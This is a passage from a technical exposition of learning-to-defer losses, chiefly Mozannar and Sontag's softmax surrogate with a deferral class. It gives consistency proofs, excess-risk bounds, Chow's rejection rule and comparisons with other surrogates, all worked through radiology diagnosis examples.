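| *Expert wrong:* slope | −0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 before |
| new score | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | |
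| new share | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.74 after |
| *Expert right:* slope | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | 2.77 before |
| new score | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | |
| new share | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 2.01 after |

If the expert is wrong, the network predicts "pneumonia" after the step. If the expert is right, pneumonia and deferral are tied after the step, and either would be correct.

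When the expert errs, the loss has no term that directly penalizes deferral. The deferral score falls only because it shares a softmax with the true class, and minimizing the loss raises the true class's probability.

Because of the entries with a threshold at ½, training can lower the score of the correct diagnosis even when the network already ranks it first. In the earlier example, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and 1, the correct diagnosis was pneumonia, with a share of 0.53. If the radiologist is also right, the slope on the pneumonia score is 2 × 0.53 − 1 = 0.07, so training pushes that score slightly down. A step of size 1 changes the four scores to about 1.93, 0.61, −0.14 and 1.61. Pneumonia's lead over heart failure still grows, from 1 to 1.32, because the score for heart failure falls faster. But its lead over deferral shrinks from 1 to 0.32, which brings the network closer to deferring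 on a case that it had right.

This is harmless for such a patient, since the expert was also right. But training then pushes the classifier less strongly toward confident predictions wherever the expert is good.

An example that the expert gets right also counts for more overall. Montreuil and colleagues show that the factor N multiplies both the curvature of the loss and the downward push on the options without weight. The matrix of second derivatives is N · (Diag(q) − qqᵀ), where Diag(q) is the diagonal matrix of the shares. The largest eigenvalue of this matrix of second derivatives is at most N/2. With a single expert, the increase is at most a factor of two.

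### Implementation

Mozannar and Sontag describe two changes to an existing classifier: add one output unit for deferral, and replace the cross-entropy with the new loss. In pseudocode, with the deferral score last:

```
# training
for each batch of (x, y, expert_right):      # expert_right is 1 or 0
    g     = network(x)                       # K + 1 scores
    log_q = log_softmax(g)                   # over all K + 1
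    loss  = mean(-log_q[y] - expert_right * log_q[K+1])
    take a gradient step on loss

# use
g = network(x)
if g[K+1] >= max(g[1], ..., g[K]):
    ask the expert and return the expert's answer
else:
    return the class with the largest score
```

The maximum in the last part is over the classes only, and ties go to the expert, as in the best rule. The definition given here is from the body of the paper. The pseudocode in the original appendix instead computes r(x) as a sign, −1 or +1, and then lets the classifier answer if r(x) = 0. Taken literally, this would send every input except exact ties to the expert.

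For CIFAR-10, Mozannar and Sontag used a standard image network with 11 outputs, ten for the classes and one for deferral. They also tried a separate network for the deferral score and observed identical results. The scores can come from different networks as long as all K + 1 of them enter the same normalizing sum in the softmax.

A hospital can adjust the number of deferrals after training by deferring when g_⊥ − max g_k is at least some threshold τ, rather than 0. For example, to have the model answer 80% of cases, it sets τ at the 80th percentile of this difference in a sample of patients. Mozannar and Sontag used this method to compare systems at the same coverage, which is the fraction of inputs the model answers.

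Training uses only whether the expert's label m was correct, not m itself. A radiologist who mistakes pneumonia for heart failure and one who mistakes it for a healthy chest produce the same loss. The discarded information could help a system that combined the classifier's and the radiologist's opinions, since a radiologist's typical confusions are evidence about the true diagnosis. Here the expert's answer is final, so only its correctness affects the error rate.

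Training data is easier to get because the loss uses only whether the expert was right on each example, not what the expert predicted. A hospital could train on an audit that records only which past readings were correct. If the expert has read only some of the images, a second model can predict whether the expert would have been right on the rest, as Mozannar and Sontag did in one of their experiments. This is binary classification, however many diagnoses there are. The true label y must still be known for every example.

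### One softmax against two heads

L_mix weights two losses by the gate's probability π and uses separate softmaxes for the classes and the gate. L_CE sums log probabilities from a single softmax over all K + 1 options, which are the K classes and deferral.

The weights in L_mix are outputs of the model, whereas those in L_CE come from the data and stay fixed during training. This is why L_CE is convex in all its scores together and L_mix is not. The difference is clear when the system is badly wrong about whether to defer. Suppose the expert is right, the classifier gives the true disease a probability of only 0.1, and the gate has π = 0.01. The slope of L_mix with respect to the gate's score (the log-odds of π) is π(1 − π) · (𝟙{m ≠ y} + log p_y), which is about 0.0099 × (−2.30) = −0.02, so training hardly changes the gate. With a deferral share of 0.01 under L_CE, the slope is 2 × 0.01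 − 1 = −0.98, more than 40 times as steep.

L_CE also avoids the mismatch in units that made L_mix defer too much, because the classifier and the expert both enter it as the log of a probability from the same softmax.

The deferral share q_⊥ should be compared with the largest class share, not with 0.5, the threshold the 2018 system applies to its gate π. The table of slopes shows that under L_CE, once q_⊥ exceeds 0.5, every example pushes the deferral score down, whether the expert was right or wrong. Even for an expert who never errs, training pulls q_⊥ towards 0.5 and no further, so a system that deferred only when q_⊥ > 0.5 would hardly ever defer.

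L_CE has no counterpart to the factor 1 − π, which helped small networks under L_mix. The term −log q_y keeps its full weight on every example, including those that the system will always defer. A classifier with limited capacity therefore uses some of that capacity on cases that it will never answer. Mozannar and Sontag provide an adjustable version, L_CE^α, which multiplies the class term by α on the examples that the expert gets right.

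## Proof that the loss recovers the best deferral rule

Mozannar and Sontag proved, by setting derivatives to zero, that minimizing the expected L_CE over all functions produces the Bayes-optimal rule. Rewriting the expected loss as a cross-entropy gives the same formulas with less calculus. It also bounds how much worse than the Bayes-optimal rule the learned rule can be when training only comes close to the minimum.

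### Reducing the problem to one image

As with the deferral loss, the scores at one image don't constrain the scores at another, so we can minimize the expected loss at each image separately.

Those separately chosen scores must also together form a measurable function, since the theorem covers all measurable functions. Measurability is a technical condition that only excludes functions too irregular to have an average. The best scores are log η_y(x) for the classes and log a(x) for deferral, and these are measurable because η and a are.

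Now fix x. The shares q are then fixed numbers, and patients with this image differ only in their true label y and the radiologist's label m. The class term of the loss, −log q_y, equals −log q_k with probability η_k, so its average is −Σ_k η_k log q_k. The deferral term, −log q_⊥, is the same number for all these patients, but it counts only for those whom the radiologist diagnosed correctly. Their fraction is

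Σ_y η_y · P(M = y | X = x, Y = y) = Σ_y P(M = y, Y = y | X = x) = P(M = Y | X = x) = a(x).

The expected loss at x is therefore

C(q) = −Σ_y η_y log q_y − a log q_⊥.

This step does not require the radiologist to work from the image alone. The records may link m to y to any degree, and that link affects C(q) only through a(x).

### The optimal shares

The class weights η_y sum to 1 and the deferral weight is a, so the weights in C(q) sum to 1 + a. Dividing each weight by this total gives a probability distribution over the K + 1 options:

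q*_y = η_y / (1 + a) for each class, and q*_⊥ = a / (1 + a).

In terms of q*, the expected loss is

C(q) = (1 + a) · [−Σ_i q*_i log q_i],

where i runs over the classes and ⊥. The bracket is an ordinary cross-entropy with q* in the role of the label probabilities. Since 1 + a does not depend on the scores, only the bracket matters for the minimum.

Subtracting the bracket's value at q = q* leaves

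KL(q*‖q) = Σ_i q*_i log(q*_i / q_i),

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far q is from q*. It is never negative. To see this, apply the inequality −log t ≥ 1 − t to t = q_i / q*_i in each term:

KL(q*‖q) ≥ Σ_i q*_i · (1 − q_i / q*_i) = Σ_i (q*_i − q_i) = 1 − 1 = 0.

The inequality is strict unless t = 1, so the divergence is zero only when q = q*. The shares q* are thus the unique minimizer of C. (This assumes that every q*_i is positive; zeros need a separate argument, given below.)

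All the optimal shares have the same denominator, so they are in the same order as η_1, …, η_K and a. The class with the largest share is therefore the class with the largest η, and the deferral share is at least as large as every class share exactly when a ≥ max η_y. Scores are in the same order as shares because the exponential function is increasing, so choosing the largest score gives the Bayes rule, including the convention that ties go to the expert.

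For the X-ray with η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the numbers are:

| | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Neither | Defer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a = 0.6:* weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | |
| share (weight ÷ 1.6) | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.125 | **0.375** | defer |
| *a = 0.4:* weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| share (weight ÷ 1.4) | **0.357** | 0.214 | 0.143 | 0.286 | "pneumonia" |

Counting the copied examples from the previous section gives the same result. Suppose 1,000 patients have this image and the radiologist is right for 60% of them. Then 500 examples have the label "pneumonia", 300 "heart failure" and 200 "neither", and 600 copies have the label "defer". The deferral label's share is 600/1,600 = 0.375.

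L_CE also leads to the correct decision in the two cases where the earlier objectives failed. With η = (0.8, 0.2) and an expert who is right 70% of the time, the mixture-of-experts loss deferred when it should not have. Under L_CE, the two labels and the deferral class get shares of 0.47, 0.12 and 0.41, so the classifier answers. With η = (0.5, 0.5) and the same expert, the blended predictions led the classifier to answer when it should have deferred. Under L_CE, the shares are 0.29, 0.29 and 0.41, so the system defers.

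An option's share is lower than the probability that it is right. In the first case, pneumonia has a share of 0.3125, although half of these patients have it. Montreuil and colleagues note that the shared normalization keeps the Bayes ordering but changes the raw probabilities. At the exact optimum, dividing each share by 1 − q_⊥ recovers the original probabilities: 0.3125/0.625 = 0.5 for pneumonia and 0.375/0.625 = 0.6 for the radiologist.

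### The same argument for arbitrary costs

L_CE is a special case of L̃_CE, the loss for general costs c(i), which weights −log q_i by max_j c(j) − c(i). Mozannar and Sontag's Proposition 1 states that minimizing it leads to the option with the lowest expected cost. The proof has the same steps. At a fixed x, let

w_i = E[max_j c(j) − c(i) | X = x]

be the expected weight on option i, and let W be the sum of these weights. No w_i is negative. The expected loss is −Σ_i w_i log q_i, which is W times the cross-entropy of q with respect to the distribution w_i / W. The optimal shares are therefore w_i / W, and the largest belongs to the option with the largest w_i. Since E[max_j c(j) | X = x] is the same for every option, that is the option with the smallest E[c(i) | X = x].

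The division fails if W = 0. In that case all options have the same cost for every patient with this image, the loss is zero whatever the scores are, and any choice is optimal. With 0-1 costs and an expert, W = 1 + a, so W is never 0.

If each reading by the radiologist with a = 0.6 also carries a charge of 0.3, the expected costs of the four options are 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The largest cost is 1 when the radiologist is right and 1.3 when the radiologist is wrong, or 1.12 on average. Subtracting each expected cost from 1.12 gives expected weights of 0.62, 0.42, 0.32 and 0.42, with shares of 0.35, 0.24, 0.18 and 0.24. The system now answers "pneumonia", which is correct because it has the lowest expected cost. But the class shares are no longer in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, so dividing by 1 − q_⊥ would not recover the disease probabilities. With general costs, the shares are guaranteed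 to preserve only the order of the options.

Charusaie and colleagues use the same normalized weights to show that other consistent multiclass losses can replace the log loss.

### Why reweighting breaks the guarantee

The expected weights also show what happens with L_CE^α, which multiplies the class term by α on examples that the expert gets right. Mozannar and Sontag remark that this loss is no longer consistent when α differs from 1. The deferral weight is still a, but the weight on class y becomes

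η_y · [1 − (1 − α) · P(M = y | X = x, Y = y)].

Suppose the radiologist is right 40% of the time whichever diagnosis is true, and α = 0. The class weights fall to 0.3, 0.18 and 0.12, while the deferral weight remains 0.4. The system therefore defers and is wrong 60% of the time, although answering "pneumonia" would be wrong only 50% of the time. Any α up to 0.5 has the same effect in this example. Values of α above 1 bias the system against deferring. If the radiologist is instead right 60% of the time and α = 2, the weight on pneumonia is 0.8 and the deferral weight is 0.6, so the system answers "pneumonia" when it should defer.

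Reweighting can even change the diagnosis. Suppose the radiologist recognizes half of the pneumonia cases and none of the cases in the other classes, so that a = 0.25. At α = 0 the class weights are 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the system predicts heart failure, which is wrong 70% of the time. Reweighting can still help a model too limited to learn the Bayes rule, but the case for using it has to rest on that benefit.

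### Loose ends in the published proof

Mozannar and Sontag fix the deferral score at an arbitrary value, which doesn't restrict the possible shares because adding the same number to every score leaves the shares unchanged. They then set the derivative of the loss with respect to each of the K class scores to zero. For class i, this derivative is (1 + a) q_i − η_i, so q_i = η_i / (1 + a). The class shares sum to 1/(1 + a), so the deferral share is the remainder, a/(1 + a).

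They instead take another derivative to find the deferral share, but their printed formula has a mistake. Its left side is exp(g_⊥) divided by the sum of the exponentials over the classes, excluding ⊥. That ratio is q_⊥ / (1 − q_⊥), which equals a at the optimum, but the printed right side is a/(1 + a). With a = 0.6, the printed formula gives q_⊥ = 0.27. The class shares sum to 0.625, so the total would be 0.90 instead of 1. Including ⊥ in the denominator corrects the formula.

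A more substantial gap arises when q* contains zeros. The theorem states that some pair of functions attains the minimum, but softmax shares are always positive. Suppose the radiologist is always wrong on the example image, so that a = 0 and q* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0). If deferral has a small share ε and the classes divide the rest in the right proportions, the expected loss is 1.03 − log(1 − ε). As ε shrinks, the loss falls towards 1.03 but never reaches it, and the deferral score goes to −∞. The same happens whenever the image rules out a disease. So in general the loss has an infimum, a value it can approach as closely as desired, but no minimizer. The proof that KL is non-negative still works if the sum is taken over the options with q*_i > 0. A complete proof must also show that models with nearly the lowest loss make nearly the best decisions, which the bound in the next part does.

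According to the theorem, L_CE is also never smaller than the 0-1 deferral loss. The published argument is that whenever the system errs, some other option has at least as large a share as the true class, so q_y ≤ ½ and −log q_y ≥ 1. The last step holds for base-2 logarithms, but with natural logarithms, which deep-learning software uses, −log ½ is only 0.693. Suppose a patient has pneumonia, the radiologist misses it, and the shares are 0.45 for pneumonia, 0.02 and 0.03 for the other two classes, and 0.50 for deferral. The system defers and is wrong, so the deferral loss is 1, but L_CE is −ln 0.45 = 0.80. Dividing L_CE by ln 2 restores the upper bound without moving the minimum, so the consistency result is unaffected.

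Even the corrected bound is uninformative if the expert is right more than half the time. When the expert is right, L_CE is at least 2 ln 2, so L_CE / ln 2 is at least 2. Its average over all examples therefore exceeds 1, which puts the bound on the error rate above 100%.

The value of L_CE also cannot be used to compare experts. For the example image, the lowest expected loss is 1.87 with the radiologist who is right 40% of the time and 2.09 with the one who is right 60% of the time, even though the better radiologist reduces the lowest possible error from 0.5 to 0.4. The useful quantity is how far the loss is above its minimum.

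None of these slips overturns the main result. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, still describes the 2020 loss as Bayes-consistent.

### How close to the minimum is close enough

The surrogate excess is the gap between a model's expected L_CE and the lowest attainable expected L_CE. The excess error is the gap between the system's error rate and the Bayes risk. An excess-risk bound limits the excess error in terms of the surrogate excess.

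The formula for C(q) gives a surrogate excess of (1 + a) · KL(q*‖q) at a single image x. Let b be the best option at x and s the option the system selects. Option i is right with probability (1 + a) q*_i, so the excess error is (1 + a)(q*_b − q*_s).

If s differs from b, the system selected it because q_s ≥ q_b. Adding the non-negative number q_s − q_b gives

q*_b − q*_s ≤ (q*_b − q_b) + (q_s − q*_s) ≤ Σ_i |q*_i − q_i|.

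Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, bounds this last sum by √(2 · KL(q*‖q)). Putting the pieces together,

excess error ≤ (1 + a) · √(2 · KL(q*‖q)) = √(2(1 + a) · surrogate excess).

Since a(x) is at most 1, the excess error is at most twice the square root of the surrogate excess. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends the result to the average over all patients, with the expert's overall accuracy replacing a(x).

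The derivation establishes Bayes-consistency in its precise form without needing a minimizer to exist, so it also covers the case where some probabilities are zero. The rate is slow, however. A surrogate excess of 0.01 allows an excess error of up to 0.2, and a surrogate excess of 0.0001 still allows up to 0.02.

For the example image with a = 0.6, the exact margin is easy to find. Answering "pneumonia" instead of deferring has an excess error of 0.1. The network does so only if pneumonia's share exceeds the deferral share, and the cheapest way to get there is to leave the other two shares alone and make these two equal. That replaces the weights 0.5 and 0.6 by their average, 0.55, and raises the expected loss by

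0.5 · ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.55) = 0.0046.

Therefore, any network whose expected loss at this image is within 0.0046 of the minimum, 2.09, defers. The general bound guarantees deferral only when the loss is within 0.1² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.0031 of the minimum, about two-thirds of the actual margin.

The same calculation works for any two options that are right with probabilities u > v. Making their shares equal raises the surrogate loss by at least (u − v)² / (2(u + v)), and by almost exactly that when u and v are close. A wrong choice with excess error u − v can therefore have a surrogate excess on the order of (u − v)², so no analysis can remove the square root from the bound. The factor of 2 can't be improved either. If the expert is always right and the classifier nearly always is, then u + v is close to 2, and wrongly keeping the case comes arbitrarily close to the bound.

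### Comparison with the published bounds

Charusaie and colleagues state their bound using a calibration function ψ, chosen so that ψ(excess error) is at most the surrogate excess. For L̃_CE with K classes and costs of size at most M, they prove that ψ(x) = x² / (16MK) satisfies this condition. With 0-1 costs, M = 1, so the excess error is at most 4√K times the square root of the surrogate excess. The short derivation above corresponds to ψ(x) = x²/4.

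Their proof also uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Pinsker's inequality, but it is looser in two places. It bounds the errors in q_b and q_s separately, each by √(2 · KL), although both are terms in a single sum of absolute differences that √(2 · KL) already bounds. This doubles the bound on the excess error. It then replaces W, the sum of the expected weights, with its largest possible value under general costs, 2KM. For deferral with 0-1 costs, W is 1 + a, which is at most 2, so a bound for L_CE that keeps W does not grow with the number of classes.

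It isn't needed for general costs either. The calculation with two competing options applies to any weights w_b and w_s and gives an excess cost of at most √(2(w_b + w_s) · surrogate excess). If all costs are between 0 and M, both weights are at most M, so the bound is 2√(M · surrogate excess).

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, derive a bound that, for one expert and the log loss, is 2√2 times the square root of the surrogate excess. The direct derivation multiplies the square root by the total weight 1 + a and divides the surrogate excess inside it by the same weight. Mao and colleagues replace the first weight by its largest value, 2, and the second by its smallest, 1, which accounts for the extra factor of √2. Their bound is looser, but their theorem also covers many other base losses and restricted classes of models.

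| Bound for one expert, 0-1 costs | Limit on excess error | Surrogate excess 0.0001, K = 3 | Surrogate excess 0.0001, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct derivation | 2 √excess | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Mao and colleagues | 2√2 √excess | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Charusaie and colleagues | 4√K √excess | 0.069 | 0.400 |

The square root also affects how much data a guarantee requires. Charusaie and colleagues combine their calibration function with a bound on the difference between the loss on n training examples and the expected loss. For a fixed class of models, that difference shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so the bound on the error shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4). Halving the error bound takes about 16 times as many patients, compared with four times for a method that could minimize the error count directly. These are worst-case guarantees, and actual training may do much better.

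*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) applies a bound of this type to cases that arrive one at a time, where the system learns only whether the option it chose was correct. Under the paper's assumptions, the total deferral loss over T cases exceeds that of the best fixed model in its linear class by an amount that grows no faster than T^(2/3), so the average excess per case goes to zero as T grows.

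### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers the class of all measurable functions. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) emphasizes that Bayes-consistency gives no information about a smaller class. The excess-risk bound still holds for a network of fixed size, but the surrogate excess then includes an approximation error that more data cannot remove.

The theorem also assumes exact minimization over the whole population of patients, not over a hospital's sample. If no image appears twice in the sample, a flexible enough network can fit each recorded outcome separately. It can split the weight equally between the true disease and deferral where the radiologist was right, and put nearly all the weight on the true disease where the radiologist was wrong. These weights minimize the training loss without estimating η or a. Gradient descent is also not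 guaranteed to reach the minimum, because although L_CE is convex in the scores, a neural network's scores are not a convex function of its weights.

a(x) is specific to the expert whose decisions are in the training data. If a different radiologist takes over, or the same one loses access to the records, the optimal class scores log η_y(x) do not change, but the deferral score log a(x) is wrong. The theorem then no longer applies to the system's deferral decisions.

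## Deferral at a fixed price

In the simplest deferral problem, every deferral incurs the same loss c, whatever the image, so the loss does not include a(x). Suppose the hospital can send any patient for a scan that always settles the diagnosis, and it considers a scan 0.3 times as bad as a misdiagnosis. The loss on one patient is then 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c = 0.3 for a scan. Researchers call this problem classification with rejection, or abstention, and it is decades older than learning to defer.

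### Chow's rule

For a given image, the best answer is wrong with probability 1 − max η, and deferring costs c. Deferring is therefore at least as good when c ≤ 1 − max η, or

max η_y(x) ≤ 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published on the problem in 1957 and 1970. At c = 0.3, the hospital orders a scan unless some diagnosis has a probability above 0.7. Many papers assume c < ½, so that the system never gives an answer that is more likely wrong than right. With K classes, max η is at least 1/K, so the system never defers when c is above 1 − 1/K.

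When the price of deferral is fixed, the model's own confidence is enough to decide whether to defer, which is not the case with a real expert. The obvious method is to train an ordinary classifier with cross-entropy and defer when its largest share is at most 1 − c. If the price changes, only the threshold needs to be updated. But the method relies on the shares being good estimates of η, and neural networks are often overconfident.

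### A separate function for rejection

In two 2016 papers, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri proposed learning the rejector as a separate function. According to Mao, they argued that a threshold on confidence is generally suboptimal unless the classifier is the Bayes classifier.

Their consistent losses were for two classes, with y equal to +1 or −1. The classifier outputs a number u, whose sign is its answer. The rejector outputs a number v, and the system answers if v > 0 and rejects otherwise. One of the losses is

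exp((v − y·u)/2) + c · exp(−βv),

where β is a positive constant. The first term is large when the system accepts a patient whom it misdiagnoses, and the second is large when it rejects. The sum is convex in u and v together.

To see what β should be, let η be the probability of y = +1 and average over the labels. The best u is log(η/(1 − η)), which leaves

√(η(1 − η)) · 2exp(v/2) + c · exp(−βv).

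The slope of this expression at v = 0 is √(η(1 − η)) − βc. If the slope is negative, the best v is positive and the system answers. On Chow's boundary, where the larger probability is 1 − c, the slope must be zero, so √(c(1 − c)) = βc and β = √((1 − c)/c), which is 1.53 at c = 0.3. Since √(η(1 − η)) falls as the larger probability rises, this value of β gives the right decision on both sides of the boundary.

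Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, tried to extend this to more classes. A natural extension compares the true class's score with every other class's score and adds up the exponential terms. The same calculation then has the system answer when

Σ_{j<k} √(η_j η_k) < βc.

The left side depends only on max η when there are two classes, but with three it also depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other two. Chow's boundary for c = 0.3 includes both (0.7, 0.3, 0) and (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The first gives a sum of 0.458 and requires β = 1.53, while the second gives 0.798 and requires β = 2.66, so no single β satisfies both.

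| η | Chow's rule | Sum of roots | β = 1.53 (answer below 0.458) | β = 2.66 (answer below 0.798) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.80, 0.20, 0) | answer | 0.400 | answer | answer |
| (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) | answer | 0.775 | **reject** | answer |
| (0.60, 0.40, 0) | reject | 0.490 | reject | **answer** |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | reject | 0.948 | reject | reject |

With the smaller β, the model defers on some patients it should classify, with the larger β it classifies some it should defer on, and with any value in between it makes both kinds of mistake.

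Ni and colleagues proved that the exponential and logistic versions of the older losses are not consistent with more than two classes. They also derived a general condition that makes consistency hard to achieve. On Chow's boundary, the slope at v = 0 must not depend on how the less likely classes divide their probability. They left open whether some other loss with a separate rejector could satisfy this condition. Mozannar and Sontag cite this work as showing that the older losses cannot be consistent with more than two classes, which is a slightly stronger claim than Ni and colleagues made.

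### Rejection as an extra class

The 2020 reduction handles a fixed price with no extra work. For a deferral cost c, as noted earlier, the loss is

−log q_y − (1 − c) · log q_⊥.

The average weights at x are η_y for the classes and 1 − c for deferral. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2 − c, gives the optimal shares. The deferral share is at least as large as every class share exactly when 1 − c ≥ max η, which is Chow's rule.

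At c = 0.3, the optimal deferral share is 0.7/1.7 = 0.41 for every image. For the four images in the table, the largest class shares are 0.47, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.29, so the system answers the first two and defers the others, as it should. The split of probability among the less likely classes no longer affects the decision, because the system compares the deferral score only with the highest class score.

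Mozannar and Sontag say that their loss settles the open problem of Ni and colleagues. It does provide a consistent convex loss for rejection with any number of classes. But the question was, strictly, about a separate rejector, and the extra class does away with that. *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) answers the original question, also positively. In its simplest form, one of the losses is

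(1 − p_y) · exp(v) + c · exp(−v),

where p is a softmax over the classes alone. The lowest expected value of 1 − p_y is 1 − max η, so the slope at v = 0 is (1 − max η) − c, which is negative exactly when Chow's rule says to answer. The drawback is the one that 1 − p_y had in the mixture-of-experts objective: it is not convex in the class scores.

A separate rejector can still be worth that trouble when the model is small. Mao gives an example with two labels and inputs in a disc, where one straight line bounds the region to reject and another separates the labels in the rest. A linear classifier with a linear rejector can represent this exactly. Three linear scores, one per label and one for rejection, cannot do so if the lines cross inside the disc. Both label scores would have to equal the rejection score along the rejection line, so the boundary between the labels would have to be that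 same line.

Mao also compared the 2020 loss, at a fixed price, with a two-stage method that first trains an ordinary classifier, then freezes it and trains only the rejection score. The second stage raises that score on examples the classifier gets wrong and lowers it, with weight c, on all examples.

| Dataset | Price c | Average cost, 2020 loss | Average cost, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 4.48% | 3.22% |
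| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.15 | 10.40% | 9.54% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.03 | 1.61% | 0.93% |

A system that rejected everything would have an average cost of c. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 loss, although consistent, therefore gained only about half a percentage point over having no classifier.

### One yes-or-no question per class

Chow's rule uses less information than η. If c = 0.2, it makes no difference whether pneumonia has a probability of 0.88 or 0.96, since both are above 0.8. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, built a method on this observation. It trains K binary classifiers, each of which decides only whether its own class has a probability above 1 − c. Their loss is

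c · φ(g_y) + (1 − c) · Σ_{k≠y} φ(−g_k),

where φ is a loss for binary classification, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − t). For class k, the average weight on a positive score is cη_k and the average weight on a negative score is (1 − c)(1 − η_k). The first is larger exactly when η_k > 1 − c. At c = 0.3, a disease with probability 0.8 has weights of 0.24 and 0.14, so its score should be positive, whereas at probability 0.5 the weights are 0.15 and 0.35.

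The system rejects if no score is positive or if two or more are. The second case can happen only with imperfectly trained classifiers. At the optimum, because c < ½, a score is positive only if its class has a probability above one half, and two classes cannot both meet that condition.

Both methods reduce rejection to cost-sensitive classification, but neither loss is a special case of the other. The 2020 loss adds a class and uses the logarithm. The later loss has no rejection score, and Charoenphakdee and colleagues proved that it is consistent for exactly those φ that are consistent in ordinary binary classification, including some that cannot estimate probabilities. However, their method assumes a constant cost of deferring, while the 2020 loss allows that cost to vary from case to case, as it must with a real expert.

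The freedom to choose φ helped when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels at random. A sigmoid loss, which is bounded and so limits the influence of any one wrong label, then did best in most of their tests. The 2020 loss rejected more often than the other methods, which sometimes hurt its results. But on the multiclass tasks it avoided the overconfidence of ordinary cross-entropy with a threshold, whose rejections hardly changed with the price even after its confidence was corrected.

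### From a price to a real expert

Before proposing the extra class, one might try to put a real expert into the two-class loss with a separate rejector. Mozannar and Sontag work this out in an appendix. With no minimum charge for deferring, the constant c in the loss becomes 𝟙{m ≠ y}, whose average at x is the expert's error probability, 1 − a(x). The calculation for a fixed price then carries over with 1 − a(x) in place of c, and consistency requires

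β = √(a(x) / (1 − a(x))).

So β has to vary with the expert's accuracy on each image, which the hospital does not know. Suppose the radiologist is right 90% of the time on one kind of image and 60% on another. The correct values of β are then 3 and 1.22. If the hospital uses 3 throughout, the system answers on the second kind whenever √(η(1 − η)) < 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, which is always true. It therefore answers even when it would do no better than chance and the radiologist would be right 60% of the time. If the hospital uses 1.22 throughout, the system defers images of the first kind even when it would be wrong 5% of the time and the radiologist 10%.

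The hospital could estimate a(x) first, but it would then have one side of the comparison that the rejector is supposed to learn. The published formula also requires an expert who is right at least half the time, a condition that Mozannar and Sontag don't state. For a = 0.3, the formula gives β = 0.65, so the system defers an image with η = 0.6 even though the expert is wrong 70% of the time and the classifier only 40%. L_CE avoids both problems because the term 𝟙{m = y} gives the deferral score an average weight of a(x), so nobody needs to know a(x).

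### Adding a consultation fee

Now suppose that each consultation with the radiologist costs 0.2 on top of any error. For a pneumonia patient, the weights on pneumonia, heart failure, neither and deferral are

- (1, 0, 0, 0.8) when the radiologist is right,
- (1.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0) when the radiologist is wrong.

When the radiologist is wrong, the wrong classes receive some weight, as they did with the earlier charge of 0.3, because paying for a wrong opinion costs more than predicting a wrong class.

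Averaged over patients with the same image, the weight on class k is η_k + 0.2(1 − a), and the weight on deferral is 0.8a. The system defers when 0.8a ≥ max η + 0.2 − 0.2a, which simplifies to

a ≥ max η + 0.2.

The expert must therefore be more accurate than the classifier by at least the fee. For η = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the average weights are:

| a | Pneumonia | Heart failure | Neither | Defer | Decision |
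|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | **0.58** | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 | "pneumonia" |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.56 | tie |
| 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.24 | **0.64** | defer |

The extra weights reward a wrong diagnosis during training, but the deferral rule would be wrong without them. With weights of (1, 0, 0, 0.8) and (1, 0, 0, 0), the system would defer whenever 0.8a ≥ max η. At a = 0.65 and max η = 0.5, it would defer even though the expected loss from deferring is 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.55 and its own error probability is only 0.5.

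Mao and colleagues give deferral a weight of one minus its cost and give wrong classes no weight. Their analysis assumes that deferral never costs more than 1, which rules out this fee. If the hospital used their formula anyway, deferral would have a weight of −0.2 whenever the radiologist was wrong, and training could lower the loss on that patient without limit by shrinking q_⊥ toward zero.

The hospital also cannot train with plain L_CE and imitate the fee by raising the threshold on g_⊥ − max g_k. At the optimum this difference is log(a / max η), so a threshold sets a minimum ratio between the two accuracies, whereas a fee sets a minimum difference. A ratio of 1.4 is correct for max η = 0.5, where it requires a ≥ 0.7. For max η = 0.75 it requires a ≥ 1.05, so the system would never defer, even to a radiologist who is always right and would remove an error probability of 0.25 for a fee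 of 0.2. If the shares are accurate, the hospital can do better by dividing them by 1 − q_⊥, which recovers η and a, and deferring when a ≥ max η + 0.2. It can then change the fee without retraining.

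## Other surrogates for the same cost-sensitive problem

The formula for L̃_CE combines two separate choices. The costs determine the weights max_j c(j) − c(i), and −log q_i is an ordinary classification loss. Charusaie and colleagues kept the weights and let any multiclass loss take the place of the logarithm. If ℓ(i, g) is the loss of the scores g when the correct label is i, their family is

ℓ̃(c, g) = Σ_i (max_j c(j) − c(i)) · ℓ(i, g).

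They proved that ℓ̃ is consistent for the costs whenever ℓ is consistent for ordinary classification. It is also convex whenever ℓ is, because the weights are never negative.

### Any consistent loss will do

The reason is easiest to see with the plain error count in place of ℓ. Let w_i be the weight on option i and W the sum of the weights. A system that picks option s pays every weight except its own:

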